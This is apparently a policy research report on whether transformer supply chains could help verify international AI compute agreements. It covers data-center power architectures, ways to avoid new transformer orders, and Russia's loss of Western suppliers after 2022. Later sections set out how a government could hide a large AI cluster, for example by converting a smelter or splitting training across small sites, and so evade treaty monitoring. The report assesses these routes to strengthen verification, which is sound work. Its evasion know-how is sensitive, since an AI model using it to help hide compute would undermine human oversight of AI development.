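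However, the lack of such an order would not rule out AI, because the Nvidia racks arriving in late 2026 and 2027 draw 180 to 220 kW and can still use alternating current. Only the denser generation after them requires 800 volts at the rack. Suppliers are not scarce either, since more than 80 companies are building products to the common specification, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

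### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer would replace both the distribution transformer and the separate converter. Semiconductor switches first turn the medium-voltage supply into direct current, then switch it on and off at least 20,000 times a second. A small transformer lowers the voltage, and a final stage delivers 800 volts of direct current. Because each cycle is so short, the core needs to carry much less magnetic flux and can be about 90 percent smaller than in an ordinary transformer.

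Solid-state transformers do not replace the main transformers. Siemens and Reinhausen, the German tap changer specialist, are developing one for up to 36 kV, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Reinhausen develop DC power solutions for AI data centers* (2026). A site on a 138 kV line would still need its three 60 MVA main transformers. Downstream of those, about 18 solid-state transformers of 4.2 MW each could supply 75 MW of computing, not counting spares, while ordinary distribution transformers supplied the cooling.

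The technology is attracting companies that have never made large transformers. The start-ups Heron Power, DG Matrix and Amperesand raised a combined $280 million in a year, according to Miller (2026). Two solar equipment makers are also entering the market. SolarEdge is testing its conversion stage in a laboratory, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026), and Enphase will use switches from the chipmaker Infineon, according to Electronic Design's *900-V Bidirectional GaN Powers Solid-State Transformers Key to AI* (2026). Eaton, Vertiv and Taiwan's Delta are developing products as well. Chinese trade media report that China XD has already installed 2.4 MW units in data centers.

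Even so, the market could be fairly concentrated at first. These companies, the start-up Novos Power, and the partnership between Siemens and Reinhausen total only 11 suppliers, although the list is surely incomplete. As of May 2026, none had completed data center certification by UL, the main American product-safety certifier. Bontigui and colleagues do not expect wide use until early 2029. Vertiv plans to release a 34.5 kV version in the first quarter of that year, according to jasonagee's *Solid-State Transformers and the AI Factory*.

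One factory could also supply a large share of the market. Heron Power is building a US plant with a stated capacity of 40 GW, nearly half the growth Wood Mackenzie expects in US data center capacity between 2026 and 2030. If the plant succeeds, Heron's order book could cover more AI sites than the order books of most transformer makers.

Another possible chokepoint is the silicon-carbide switches that handle the medium voltage. The most suitable ones withstand at least 3,300 volts, and chipmakers still produce them in limited quantities. But a data center does not have to use them, because researchers at ETH Zurich found that an ordinary transformer with a modern converter can match a solid-state transformer's efficiency and functions. An owner wanting to avoid a small group of closely watched suppliers could therefore buy 800-volt converters from one company and ordinary 2.5 MVA transformers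 from any of dozens of others.

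## Powering a site without ordering a new large transformer

Because American buyers typically wait more than two years for a new power transformer, a developer that can do without one may open its data center a year or two earlier. Some developers build beside a power plant or take over the substation of a closed factory. Others install used or rented transformers, or generate power on site at a voltage low enough to supply the buildings directly. They do this to save time and money, and most are open about it. But some of these methods add nothing to transformer makers' order books, and others add an order that doesn't look like one for a data center.

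### Co-location at a power plant

Co-location means building a data center next to a power plant and connecting it to the plant's own equipment. The plant's step-up transformers send power through a switchyard to the grid's lines, and the need for new transformers depends on where the data center connects:

- Between the generator and the step-up transformer, the power is still at medium voltage, so the data center needs no high-voltage transformer. Power plants already supply their own pumps and fans from this point. But 150 MW at 24 kV means about 3,800 amperes, and workers would have to cut into the heavy conductors beside the generator while the plant was shut down.
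- Between the step-up transformer and the plant's meter, the power is at high voltage. The industry calls this "behind the meter". The step-up transformers are already there, but the data center needs new ones to bring the voltage back down.
- On the grid side of the meter, or "in front of the meter", the data center also needs its own main transformers, and the grid can supply it when the plant stops.

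Connecting at high voltage can therefore mean the utility doesn't have to add new lines or large transformers elsewhere on the grid, but the data center still has to buy its own large transformers.

The best-documented case is the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Talen Energy operates. It has two 1,260 MW units. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, recounts much of the history in *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). In April 2021 PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, filed an agreement to study large data centers behind the plant's meter. A 2023 agreement allowed up to 150 MW behind each unit. Talen had to install protection that would keep the data center from drawing grid power and disconnect it if the plant's own supply failed.

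Talen later sold the 1,200-acre campus to Amazon for $650 million, and Amazon planned to develop up to 960 MW there, according to Data Center Frontier's *AWS Eyes 960 MW for Newly Acquired Nuclear Power Data Center*. PJM asked FERC to raise the limit from 300 to 480 MW. PJM had found that anything above 480 MW would require grid upgrades, even though the data center was not supposed to use the grid. FERC refused in November 2024 because PJM had not shown that the agreement's special terms were necessary.

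In June 2025 Talen and Amazon changed their arrangement so that Talen would supply up to 1,920 MW to Amazon data centers across Pennsylvania and the local utility, PPL, would deliver it over the grid, according to Power Magazine. The companies planned to switch during a refueling outage in spring 2026.

Neither version avoided new transformers. Talen chose the contractor Linxon to build three substations with Hitachi Energy products, according to Pennsylvania Business Report. One lowers 500 kV to 69 kV and another lowers 230 kV to 69 kV. 69 kV is too high for distribution transformers, so the power needs another step down before it reaches the data halls. At 300 MW, each step needs 316 MVA of transformer capacity, or 632 MVA in total, not counting spares. A site that went straight from 230 kV to 34.5 kV would need half as much.

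The site kept some of this equipment when it switched to grid delivery. PPL Electric Utilities (2025) asked the state regulator to approve new lines from the plant's switchyards to two substations the customer already owned and to a new one that would lower the voltage from 230 kV to 34 kV. The new substation needs its own transformers. Someone with the suppliers' records could have linked the earlier equipment to Talen and the site, but not to Amazon, because Talen placed the order while it still owned the campus.

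### The federal rules on co-location

FERC decided in December 2025 that PJM's rules for co-location were unclear and unfair. Under FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), whoever arranges grid service for a co-located data center in PJM must choose one of these:

- ordinary network service, with an interim version that PJM can interrupt until the necessary grid upgrades are complete
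- a fixed amount of firm supply from the grid, which the customer reserves for at least a year, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026)
- a fixed amount of supply that PJM can interrupt

The details are still changing. In June 2026, FERC accepted only part of PJM's new rules and asked for further filings within 60 days. It had earlier stopped PJM from moving the boundary that determines which loads count as co-located, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. On the day of the June order, FERC told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large loads.

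In October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to curtail large loads that lack matching new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM has since proposed to study large loads and new generators together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

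A co-located data center that uses the grid, even as a backup, has to apply to the grid operator whichever service it chooses, and this leaves a record for observers before the site opens. At Susquehanna, the 2021 study agreement revealed the plan well before Amazon bought the campus.

Co-location is still more common in proposals than in operation. By November 2024, PJM had received study requests for nearly 8.5 GW of data centers and other co-located loads, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. That is about a tenth of the growth in American data center capacity that Wood Mackenzie expects between 2026 and 2030, but developers will not build everything they ask about. Local governments can also block projects. Good (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania county refused in February to rezone farmland for a data center near Talen's 1,504 MW Montour gas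 plant, though Talen still planned to sign a 1,000 MW data center contract. The public learned about the site from the zoning request long before any transformer could have arrived.

### Reusing substations at closed smelters, mills and factories

A closed smelter can offer a developer a grid connection and a working substation, both of which would otherwise take years to get. Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, had a 482 MW supply and shut down in 2022, according to News From The States. Century sold it in February 2026 to TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centers. TeraWulf gets high-voltage lines, an energized substation and about 480 MW of available power, possibly more, according to E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*. About 480 MW is enough for roughly 250,000 to 280,000 H100s.

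Whether TeraWulf can keep the smelter's transformers depends on their output voltage. Some smelters connect the special transformers for their converters directly to the high-voltage line, and a data center cannot use those. Others first lower the voltage to 13.8 or 34.5 kV with ordinary main transformers, which would suit a data center. If TeraWulf has to replace the transformers, it needs about 505 MVA plus a spare, and the order will appear in a manufacturer's order book. Even then, TeraWulf avoids the wait for a new grid connection.

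Alcoa hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion by selling assets, including closed and idle smelters, according to Aluminum Market Update. Alcoa expected to complete the first sale in the first half of 2026, to a buyer who would turn the site into a data center, and said two more could follow quickly.

But a former industrial site may not have a useful substation. Alcoa stopped smelting at its Eastalco works in Maryland in 2005 and sold the site in 2021. Rowan Digital Infrastructure is now building a data center campus there, with $1.24 billion of new financing for its second phase, according to AlCircle's *Former Alcoa site in Maryland to be transformed into Rowan’s data center*. After so long, the land and its location near the grid were probably worth more than any old transformers. The developer TECfusions plans up to 3,000 MW at a former Alcoa office and industrial property near Pittsburgh,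 according to CommercialSearch's *TECfusions Unveils Massive Data Center Campus Near Pittsburgh*. Offices and workshops would never have needed nearly that much power, so almost all the equipment would have to be new.

The same applies to a 2,000 MW campus that a Spanish developer has considered building at a former AK Steel mill in Kentucky, since a steel mill draws far less power. The Hoptown Chronicle, which reports this plan, also describes a developer who wanted to use more than 300 MW of leftover transmission equipment at inactive coal mines in Bell County. The county then temporarily banned data center construction. Most ordinary factories have much less electrical capacity to reuse. The existing substation at xAI's first Memphis site, a former appliance factory, could supply only 8 MW.

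### Retired power stations and cryptocurrency mines

Retired coal plants often have electrical, transport and water infrastructure that a data center can use, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory. Their transformers are less convenient to reuse. A coal plant typically uses 5 to 8 percent of its output to run its own equipment, so a 700 MW plant has start-up transformers that can bring in perhaps 35 to 55 MW from the grid. These could supply a small data center with little modification.

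The plant's step-up transformer is much bigger, perhaps 750 MVA, and in principle it could run in reverse, taking power from a 345 kV line and delivering it at 22 kV. But the output current would be nearly 20,000 amperes, several times what ordinary medium-voltage switchgear can carry. Step-up transformers also usually lack a tap changer that works under load, so the voltage in the data center would vary with the voltage on the grid. A developer who wants several hundred megawatts is more likely to keep the lines and the switchyard and buy new main transformers.

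The utility Xcel Energy plans to finish closing its coal plant in Sherburne County, Minnesota, by 2030 and to supply a group of data centers there with solar, wind and battery power. Amazon has bought land next to the site but paused its plans, according to Fortune (2025). The Homer City project in Pennsylvania also reuses the grid connections of a closed coal plant.

Cryptocurrency mines are easier to convert because they already have transformers that lower the grid's voltage for computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count of 137 American mining sites with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. By early 2025 Core Scientific had agreed to provide about 590 MW at six sites for CoreWeave's AI chips. A conversion can keep the high-voltage lines, switchgear and main transformers, but the owner usually has to add better cooling, backup power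 and new buildings.

Conversions can also produce misleading orders. A mine that draws 100 MW through two 60 MVA transformers needs only one more to reach N+1. The maker would see an order for a single unit at an existing substation, which an observer would probably take for a replacement.

### Used, rented and spare transformers

Dealers buy transformers from utilities and closed factories, refurbish them, and sell or rent them. Refurbishment may include clean oil, new gaskets and bushings, a tap changer overhaul, and retesting. Utilities also keep spares for emergencies and may use one to connect a customer while a new unit is on order.

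The buyer has to find units with the right voltages and similar impedance. Age is another drawback, though the replacement formula that Yao and Dvorkin use suggests that many developers could accept it. Among transformers that are still working at age 30, the share that will need replacing in the next five years is:

[F(35) − F(30)] ÷ [1 − F(30)] = (0.182 − 0.094) ÷ 0.906 ≈ 10%

Almost no new transformers need replacing in their first five years. If a site has three 30-year-old units, needs only two to run, and never replaces any, the chance of losing two or more within five years is still only about 3 percent, assuming that failures are independent. A developer that expects to replace its chips after five years might prefer that risk to a two-year wait for a new transformer.

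The campus at Abilene used both an existing transformer and temporary ones. If its three temporary units were the same size as the permanent ones, about 263 MVA each, they could carry about 750 MW. The developer had also ordered permanent transformers, so the makers' records would eventually have revealed the substation. But temporary units can make a site operational before its new transformers arrive, so an observer tracking deliveries gets less warning or none.

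A maker's records show who first bought a transformer, perhaps decades ago, but rarely who owns it now. If inspectors found a used unit at a data center, they could use the serial number on its nameplate to trace where it came from. The maker's records would not help them find the data center, but dealers' sales records and road permits would be more useful for that.

No public register records these sales and loans. They are probably common as a temporary measure and for sites of up to about 200 MW. Equipping a 1,000 MW campus permanently would be much harder, because few dealers could find five matching 300 MVA units.

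### Generating power at medium voltage

A site with its own power plant may not need a high-voltage transformer. Small gas turbines and engines, from a few megawatts to several tens of megawatts each, commonly generate at 13.8 kV or less. Their power can go through medium-voltage switchgear to the distribution transformers beside the data halls.

xAI relied heavily on gas turbines in Memphis before its substation was ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an American nonprofit, counted 35 turbines there in spring 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW, or 12 MW each. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the turbines as temporary and announced the removal of some of them once the substation was working.

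The switchgear limits how much power can pass through one point. Ordinary medium-voltage switchgear carries up to about 3,000 amperes, and for three conductors the formula is:

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

At a power factor of 0.95, this gives 68 MW at 13.8 kV and 170 MW at 34.5 kV. A larger campus therefore has to split its generators into separate groups, such as one per building.

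This works at any scale, but it wastes more turbines as the site grows. A 30 MW building needs three 12 MW turbines and a fourth as a spare, so 33 such buildings would need 132. If all the buildings shared their generators through a high-voltage network, 83 turbines could supply the same 990 MW, and five more might be enough as spares. The separate design would then need 50% more turbines. A developer could also link the groups at 34.5 kV, using step-up transformers of about 15 MVA, which are far too small to be large power transformers.

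Generating power this way leaves other evidence. A 100 MW gas plant that is 35 percent efficient burns around 650,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which normally requires a pipeline. Infrared cameras can detect the plant's hot exhaust, and in the United States a plant of this size also needs air-pollution permits. An inspector with access to the turbine makers' order books could look for the generators, but many companies make small turbines and engines, and oil and gas producers buy them too.

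If the site also has a grid connection, the grid operator knows about it. The National Law Review reports that FERC told PJM to revise its rules for customers who subtract their own generation from their load, and largely upheld that decision on rehearing. A site with no grid connection would not appear in the grid operator's records.

### Whether these methods are too small to matter

The table gives rough estimates for a single site. The upper limits are not physical limits, except where the existing equipment sets them.

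| Method | Likely supply | How common | New large-transformer orders | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-location at high voltage | 100–1,000 MW | many proposals, few in operation | usually needed | grid studies, property sales, zoning requests |
| Closed smelter | 200–500 MW | a handful of sites | none if the old units fit | property sale, construction, renewed power use |
| Retired power station | 35–55 MW with start-up transformers, more with new ones | growing interest, few completed sites | needed for most large sites | property sale, grid studies, construction |
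| Cryptocurrency mine | 75 MW on average, up to 500 MW | over 100 possible American sites | none, or a single extra unit | company announcements, new cooling equipment |
| Used, rented or spare units | 50–750 MW | probably common as a temporary measure | often delayed, sometimes none | dealers' records, road permits |
| Generation at medium voltage | 10–500 MW | growing, often temporary | none | gas pipeline, air permits, heat |

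Some of these methods are too small for the largest clusters. New Carlisle's peak demand is probably more than twice the supply at Hawesville, and Microsoft's Fairwater site should be much larger still by 2028. No single substation at a closed factory or mine in these examples could support either campus. A developer could power either one with small generators, but would pay for many extra machines.

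But a given power supply can support a growing number of H100-equivalents. At the density OpenAI plans for New Mexico, 480 MW would support 1.0 to 1.2 million. That is more than New Carlisle has now, but only about a fifth of what the New Mexico campus should have by the end of 2028. A converted smelter could therefore house a cluster that would be among the largest today but not at the end of 2028.

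An agreement that limits computing power would also set an absolute limit, and the proposed limits are well below the size of the largest clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, one prohibiting clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other above 10²⁰. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so the limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which need about 17 to 20 MW and 170 to 195 MW. An average cryptocurrency mine could exceed the lower limit if it were filled with H100s, and both limits if its hardware were as dense as that planned for New Mexico.

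A government that wanted to hide a cluster would have even better options than a commercial developer. China makes more than half of the world's aluminum, and many of its smelters have their own power plants. If the government replaced the production lines of an 800 MW smelter with computers, and the existing transformers had a suitable output voltage, the site would need no new large transformers or grid connection, and its power plant would keep running much as before.

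The cooling would be harder to hide, because a smelter does not have the chillers or cooling towers that a large data center needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW if nobody tries to conceal them, though that figure comes from a single analysis. They also say that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if their owners hid them.

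Commercial sites will probably appear in the order books later, because successful ones tend to outgrow their original equipment. Abilene, for example, began with a 200 MW substation and needed five new large transformers within four years.

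## What happened when Western suppliers left Russia in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy, ABB, Schneider Electric and GE halted or wound down their business in Russia. Their withdrawal is the closest recent test of what happens to a large country when leading transformer makers refuse to supply it.

A maker can deny a country equipment by refusing to supply it, so that buyers there get it late, at a higher price or not at all. But the maker then receives no new orders from that country, so people with access to its records can no longer learn from new orders who is building what there.

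### What Russia made and bought before the war

Rosseti, the state-controlled company that runs most of Russia's grid, had been replacing imports for years. In 2013 Russian factories made 60 percent of the equipment and materials it used. By 2020 the share was above 88 percent, according to a company statement on Rustocks. Rosseti's three largest purchases that year were high-voltage transformers, gas-insulated switchgear for 110 to 220 kV, and protective relays.

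These percentages overstate Russia's independence because they count everything made in Russia, whoever owned the factory. Siemens Energy had a transformer plant in Voronezh, and Toshiba and the Russian turbine maker Power Machines had one together near St. Petersburg. There appears to be no public data on how much of the 88 percent came from such plants.

A factory in Russia could also depend on foreign parts. When relations with Turkey collapsed in late 2015, the Toshiba plant could not get its Turkish insulation through Russian customs and had to suspend work, according to Transformers Magazine's *Russian transformer industry hit by sanctions against Turkey*.

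Russia had several large makers of its own, including Elektrozavod in Moscow, Togliatti Transformer on the Volga and SVEL in Yekaterinburg. They routinely built 110 kV transformers of 63 MVA, the standard Russian size closest to the 60 MVA units that suit a 100 MW data center.

Russia lost an important source of very large transformers for reasons unrelated to Western companies' decisions. Many of the largest units on its grid came from Zaporozhtransformator in Ukraine, which could make 60,000 MVA of transformers a year. In 2012 it built 564 transformers, with an average rating of 89 MVA. In Soviet times it supplied 533 MVA single-phase units to the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia, and it later sent 15 transformers to the Boguchany dam. The conflict that began in 2014 strained this trade, and the full-scale war ended any prospect of reviving it. The Ukrainian government took control of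 the company in November 2022.

### Who left, and who took over

| Company | First step | Exit | New owner or later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | stopped new business soon after the invasion | sold its factories by October 2022 | Inter RAO, a Russian state-controlled power company |
| Hitachi Energy | parent company halted most exports in March 2022 | announced the sale in January 2023 | local managers |
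| ABB | stopped taking orders in March 2022 | decided to leave in July 2022 | most Russian staff on leave from March |
| Schneider Electric | agreed in principle to sell in April 2022 | completed the sale in autumn 2022 | local managers, under the name Systeme Electric |
| GE | suspended new projects in March 2022 | gradual | at first still supported existing power equipment |

Siemens Energy expected to lose about €400 million of operating income in its 2022 financial year because of Russia (Interfax, *Siemens Energy starts restructuring business in Russia*, 2022). In October, a Dutch subsidiary of Inter RAO took over the Voronezh transformer plant (Interfax, *Inter RAO acquires power engineering assets of Siemens Energy in Russia*). The plant stayed open, and Inter RAO planned to use it to make more gas turbine components in Russia (Reuters, *Siemens Energy sells majority stake in Russia-based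 joint venture*). This suggests Inter RAO was more worried about a shortage of turbines than of transformers.

ABB put the cost of leaving Russia at $57 million in the second quarter of 2022. It had about 750 employees there and factories in Lipetsk and the Moscow region, according to PortNews' *ABB to exit Russian market* (2022). ABB had already sold its large-transformer business to Hitachi, so its exit mainly affected smaller equipment and automation. Schneider Electric, which also supplied mostly medium- and low-voltage equipment, expected to write off up to €300 million.

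Managers who took over a supplier's Russian business did not always get its products. Ensto, a smaller Finnish supplier, transferred its Russian company and about 60 employees to local management in June 2022, but the deal excluded its brand and products. The former Russian arm of Siemens (not Siemens Energy) planned to start liquidation in February 2024 because it could no longer import goods, according to the campaign site Leave Russia.

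### What the sanctions required

The companies stopped taking new orders before the law forced most of them to. In April 2022 the European Union banned exports of a long list of goods that could strengthen Russian industry, but it gave companies until July 10 to finish contracts they had already signed. ABB and Siemens Energy had chosen to stop taking new business weeks earlier, though they may have expected the ban. Hitachi's first halt exempted equipment essential to the electricity supply, so the company evidently thought it could still legally sell some.

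From July the companies had much less choice. Siemens Energy reported that sanctions began to affect it significantly after July 10, when the transition period ended, and that they made its Russian operations unviable. The sanctions did not require it to sell the Voronezh plant, but the plant would be worth little to the company if it could not supply parts or technical help.

The Russian government also influenced the timing. By February 2023, Siemens Energy had sold its Russian business but was still waiting for the Russian president's approval to sell its local holding company (Siemens Energy, 2023). Hitachi Energy was still waiting for some regulatory clearances when it announced its sale (Hitachi Energy, 2023).

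The EU has kept extending the list. A 2025 decision published on EUR-Lex added more industrial goods. It also banned more products from transit through Russia, to make the sanctions harder to evade. Without a transit ban, a seller can declare goods for Central Asia and then leave them in Russia.

### Delays, imports and prices since 2022

In March 2022, equipment makers told Russian power companies that they would have to reschedule deliveries for modernizing thermal power plants, according to Interfax's *Power equipment makers notify generating cos of delivery delays due to sanctions* (2022). The government prepared to extend deadlines and waive fines for late projects.

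Rosseti's chief executive, Andrei Ryumin, said in June that some projects could run up to a year late but the company would not cancel any. Interfax's *Rosseti expects some projects to be pushed back, but no cancellations* (2022) also quotes him as saying that imports, mainly high-voltage equipment and communication and remote-control systems, made up no more than 10 percent of purchases for new projects. Rosseti was negotiating with Asian suppliers. Some of its large customers wanted to postpone their own projects by one or two years because they had to redesign them around different equipment.

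Russian factories could still build transformers two years later, but took longer to deliver them. In a 2024 discussion in the trade magazine Рынок Электротехники, SVEL's deputy head, Anton Tugolukov, said that Russian makers could meet demand and had room to ship more. Before the sanctions, a factory could sell one transformer and build the next with small changes. Afterward, a part in the old design might no longer be available, so engineers had to find a substitute and rework the design. Tugolukov blamed the longer delivery times on this redesign work rather than on manufacturing, since every factory has a limited number of engineers who can do it.

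Another participant, Evgeny Proskurin of ATF Group, said Russian transformers were often available sooner than foreign ones. All the participants had an interest in promoting Russian equipment, so Tugolukov's admission of delays is more credible than Proskurin's claim.

Reports from Rosseti Kuban, a regional grid company, support this. Imports rose from 8.31 percent of its equipment purchases in 2022 to 16.71 percent in 2024. In 2022, 57 percent of the imports came from Belarus and Kazakhstan, which share a customs union with Russia. Imports from outside the customs union rose from about 3.6 percent of purchases in 2022 to either 6 or 10.7 percent in 2024, depending on how one reads an unclear sentence in the report for 2024. According to that report, the company had to buy key equipment from China because Russian factories could not deliver it in time.

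Russia has other suppliers nearby, such as the Kazakh group Alageum Electric, which makes power transformers for 35 to 500 kV and lists 12 dealers in Russia. OEC, a trade-data site, puts Russia's imports of "electrical transformers" at $1.49 billion in 2023, but this customs category also includes phone chargers and industrial power converters. The total therefore does not show how many large transformers came from China or Turkey.

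The effect on prices is also hard to isolate. Metals and power equipment were already getting more expensive in 2021, and Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent after the invasion. But even if the price of all imported equipment had doubled, Rosseti's purchases for new projects would have cost at most 10 percent more, given Ryumin's figure for imports.

Some supply problems continued in 2026. In August, Vedomosti (2026) reported a plan to let buyers of industrial goods import part of an order when a Russian maker cannot supply all of it. Nevertheless, energy minister Sergei Tsivilev told President Putin on December 2 that energy companies had built up a larger emergency stock of transformers, switches and other equipment that takes a long time to make, according to RIA Novosti (2026). He did not say how large the stock was or who made the equipment.

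Russia has had much more trouble with power station equipment. Power Machines failed to deliver 30 of 36 turbines for modernizing power plants, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Interfax's *Rescheduled electricity projects in Russia total 7.34 GW* (2025) reports that Russian generating companies counted 7.34 GW of postponed projects in July 2025, partly because equipment was late. Losing foreign suppliers can therefore do more harm where a country has less experience making the equipment itself, as with large gas turbines in Russia.

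There is little public evidence on whether the loss of Western parts has made grid equipment fail more often. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Cannot Cope with Its Own Electrical Energy Deficit* (2025) puts Russia's power shortage at 25 GW, but attributes this mainly to rising demand, slow construction and worn-out power plants. The service belongs to a country at war with Russia. Ukrainian strikes on substations also make the effect of missing parts harder to isolate.

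### The hardest products to replace

Russian makers struggled more with components than with complete transformers of ordinary size:

| Product | Situation after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Tap changers | Russian production close to ready in 2024 |
| Pressboard | all from China in 2024, with a Russian factory planned by 2027 |
| Bushings | new Russian suppliers of critical materials by 2024 |
| Radiators | Russian factory planned in 2024 |
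| Monitoring systems | no Russian ones in 2022, the first available by 2024 |
| Gas-insulated switchgear | some Russian models in production, less certain at the highest voltages |
| Transformers for 750 kV and above | test center still at the planning stage in 2024 |

Russian transformer factories replaced their Western pressboard suppliers with Chinese ones, so they still depend on imports. China could now stop much of their production by withholding pressboard.

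For bushings, Sedov and Karzanova (2022) concluded that the industry could cope with the help of new suppliers in Russia and friendly countries. Sedov worked for the bushing maker Izolyator, which belonged to the group they studied. In a later article on porcelain bushing housings, Sedov described large economic losses from dependence on imports. By 2024 Tugolukov considered the problem of bushing materials solved, so solving it apparently took Russian makers about two years.

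Electronics may remain a problem for longer. ABB, Siemens, GE and Schneider Electric had supplied many of the control systems in Russian substations. Russian companies such as EKRA make relay protection and control equipment, but it may still contain foreign chips. Tugolukov called the components inside the new monitoring systems "a separate topic".

Russia's gas-insulated switchgear is hard to assess from announcements. NEC Group's *Moselectroshield products receive certification from PJSC Rosseti* describes a model that its subsidiary Moselectroshield developed under the government's import-substitution program and now makes in series. But Moselectroshield is best known for medium-voltage equipment, so the certification is not evidence that Russia can replace Western switchgear at 220 or 500 kV.

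### Whether a withdrawal could stop a data center

For a withdrawal to stop a data center, four things would have to be true:

1. The site needs equipment that the departing companies supply.
2. Domestic makers cannot build a substitute.
3. No other foreign company can deliver one in time.
4. The owner cannot take the equipment from another project or from a reserve.

The first was true of many Russian projects, so their owners had to redesign them. The second was true of some control electronics and probably of some very large or high-voltage equipment, but not of the 63 MVA transformers that a 100 MW site could use. The third was mostly false, because Rosseti Kuban bought from China what Russian factories could not deliver in time. The fourth is false for any project that a government considers important enough. Three transformers from an emergency stock would be enough for the 100 MW site.

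The documented Russian grid projects were therefore delayed but still feasible. Ryumin forecast delays of up to a year, but no later figure gives the actual average. Some smaller projects may have ended without a public announcement.

A higher price would matter even less to a data center than to a grid company, because the chips cost so much more than the transformers. Doubling the price of the three transformers at a 100 MW site would add less than 1 percent to the site's cost. A one-year delay would be more serious, but a government could avoid most of it by giving the data center priority over ordinary grid projects.

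### What the departing companies could no longer see

Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy presumably still have records of what they sold in Russia and where it went, unless they handed over the only copies with the factories. A manufacturer's records can cover decades. ZTR (2013), a reference list from Zaporozhtransformator, shows deliveries since 1970 by country and site, such as four 90 MVA transformers for two geothermal power stations in Kenya.

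Such records gradually become less accurate. An owner can move a transformer, add a second one from another maker or connect a new customer to the same substation. Service contracts help a maker notice these changes, because its engineers visit the site and order parts for it. A maker that stops providing service loses this source of information too.

New Russian orders almost disappeared from the Western companies' books. After the sale, Hitachi Energy and its former Russian business were to deal with each other as independent companies, according to Power Technology. The Russian business kept much of its staff and knowledge of customers, but Hitachi Energy had no obvious right to see that business's orders. Buyers who once went to Siemens Energy now went to Russian or Chinese factories. Anyone with full access to the order books of all five Western companies in 2026 would therefore learn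 very little about what Russia had built since 2022.

An outsider could learn more from the Russian government's publications. The energy ministry still issues long-term plans for the power system. Минэнерго России's *Схема и программа развития электроэнергетических систем России на 2024–2029 годы* (2023), for example, sets out how the country intends to meet expected demand. But a government would be unlikely to list a secret cluster in such a plan.

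This loss makes it hard for an agreement on AI to use the same manufacturers both to monitor a country and to penalize it. Inspectors could follow a country's orders for years, but if its government broke the agreement and the makers withdrew in response, the inspectors would lose the records just when they most needed them. A threat to withdraw might work better, since a country could keep its suppliers by letting them report its orders. It would agree to this only if losing them would do it more harm than disclosure, and Russia's experience suggests that the harm is moderate for a country with its own factories and access to Chinese ones.

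### How far other countries resemble Russia

China would be even harder to cut off than Russia, because its data centers can do without foreign electrical equipment. If Western companies left China, they would lose sales and could no longer see the few Chinese orders they see now, and Chinese data centers would probably face little delay.

A country with no large makers of its own would depend entirely on imports, but it could still buy from China, India or Turkey if only Western companies refused to supply it. For most countries, the effect of a withdrawal depends more on whether Chinese makers also leave than on how many companies do.

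The United States would be more exposed than Russia at the largest sizes because it has relied on imports for most of its large power transformers. American manufacturers can build 60 MVA units, but they would have to supply data centers as well as every utility and factory that had lost its foreign supplier.

Timing also limits the comparison. Russia had been preparing to do without imports since at least 2014, and it looked for new suppliers before the worldwide shortage peaked. A country that lost its suppliers without warning in 2026 would have to compete for production slots with data center developers who can pay high premiums, though China and several other countries have spare capacity for export.

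Russia's case does not directly test whether a shortage of transformers can hold back AI. The United States and its allies also banned exports of advanced chips to Russia, which restricts large AI clusters much more directly. Even if Russia had built none since 2022, the lack of chips would explain that better than the lack of transformers.

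## How much an observer could learn from the manufacturers

Most researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements would track chips, because an AI cluster cannot exist without them. Many of their proposals also use electricity as evidence, but they rarely mention transformer makers.

### Where power equipment appears in verification proposals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could each verify an agreement if fully developed: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They put information from data center suppliers in a separate list of 15 supplementary methods. They write that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden site, because data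 centers contain many specialized components besides chips. But they consider every method on this list either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade.

Evading a weak detection method can expose the owner to a better one. For example, a government that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, and an employee could report the project. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined this case in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They count 14 to 17 countries that can build full-size submarines, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables such a site needs. That is a much tighter chokepoint than transformer manufacturing, but they warn that it could disappear if shipyards began to mass-produce the capsules that house the data centers.

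Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies study power grids and off-grid generation, and look for purchases of data center components. Reading a transformer maker's orders would be one way to do this. But they expect tracking chips to be more reliable than tracking data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would not need a large power transformer. Twenty such sites might be able to train a model together, and Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined government could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than using one large site.

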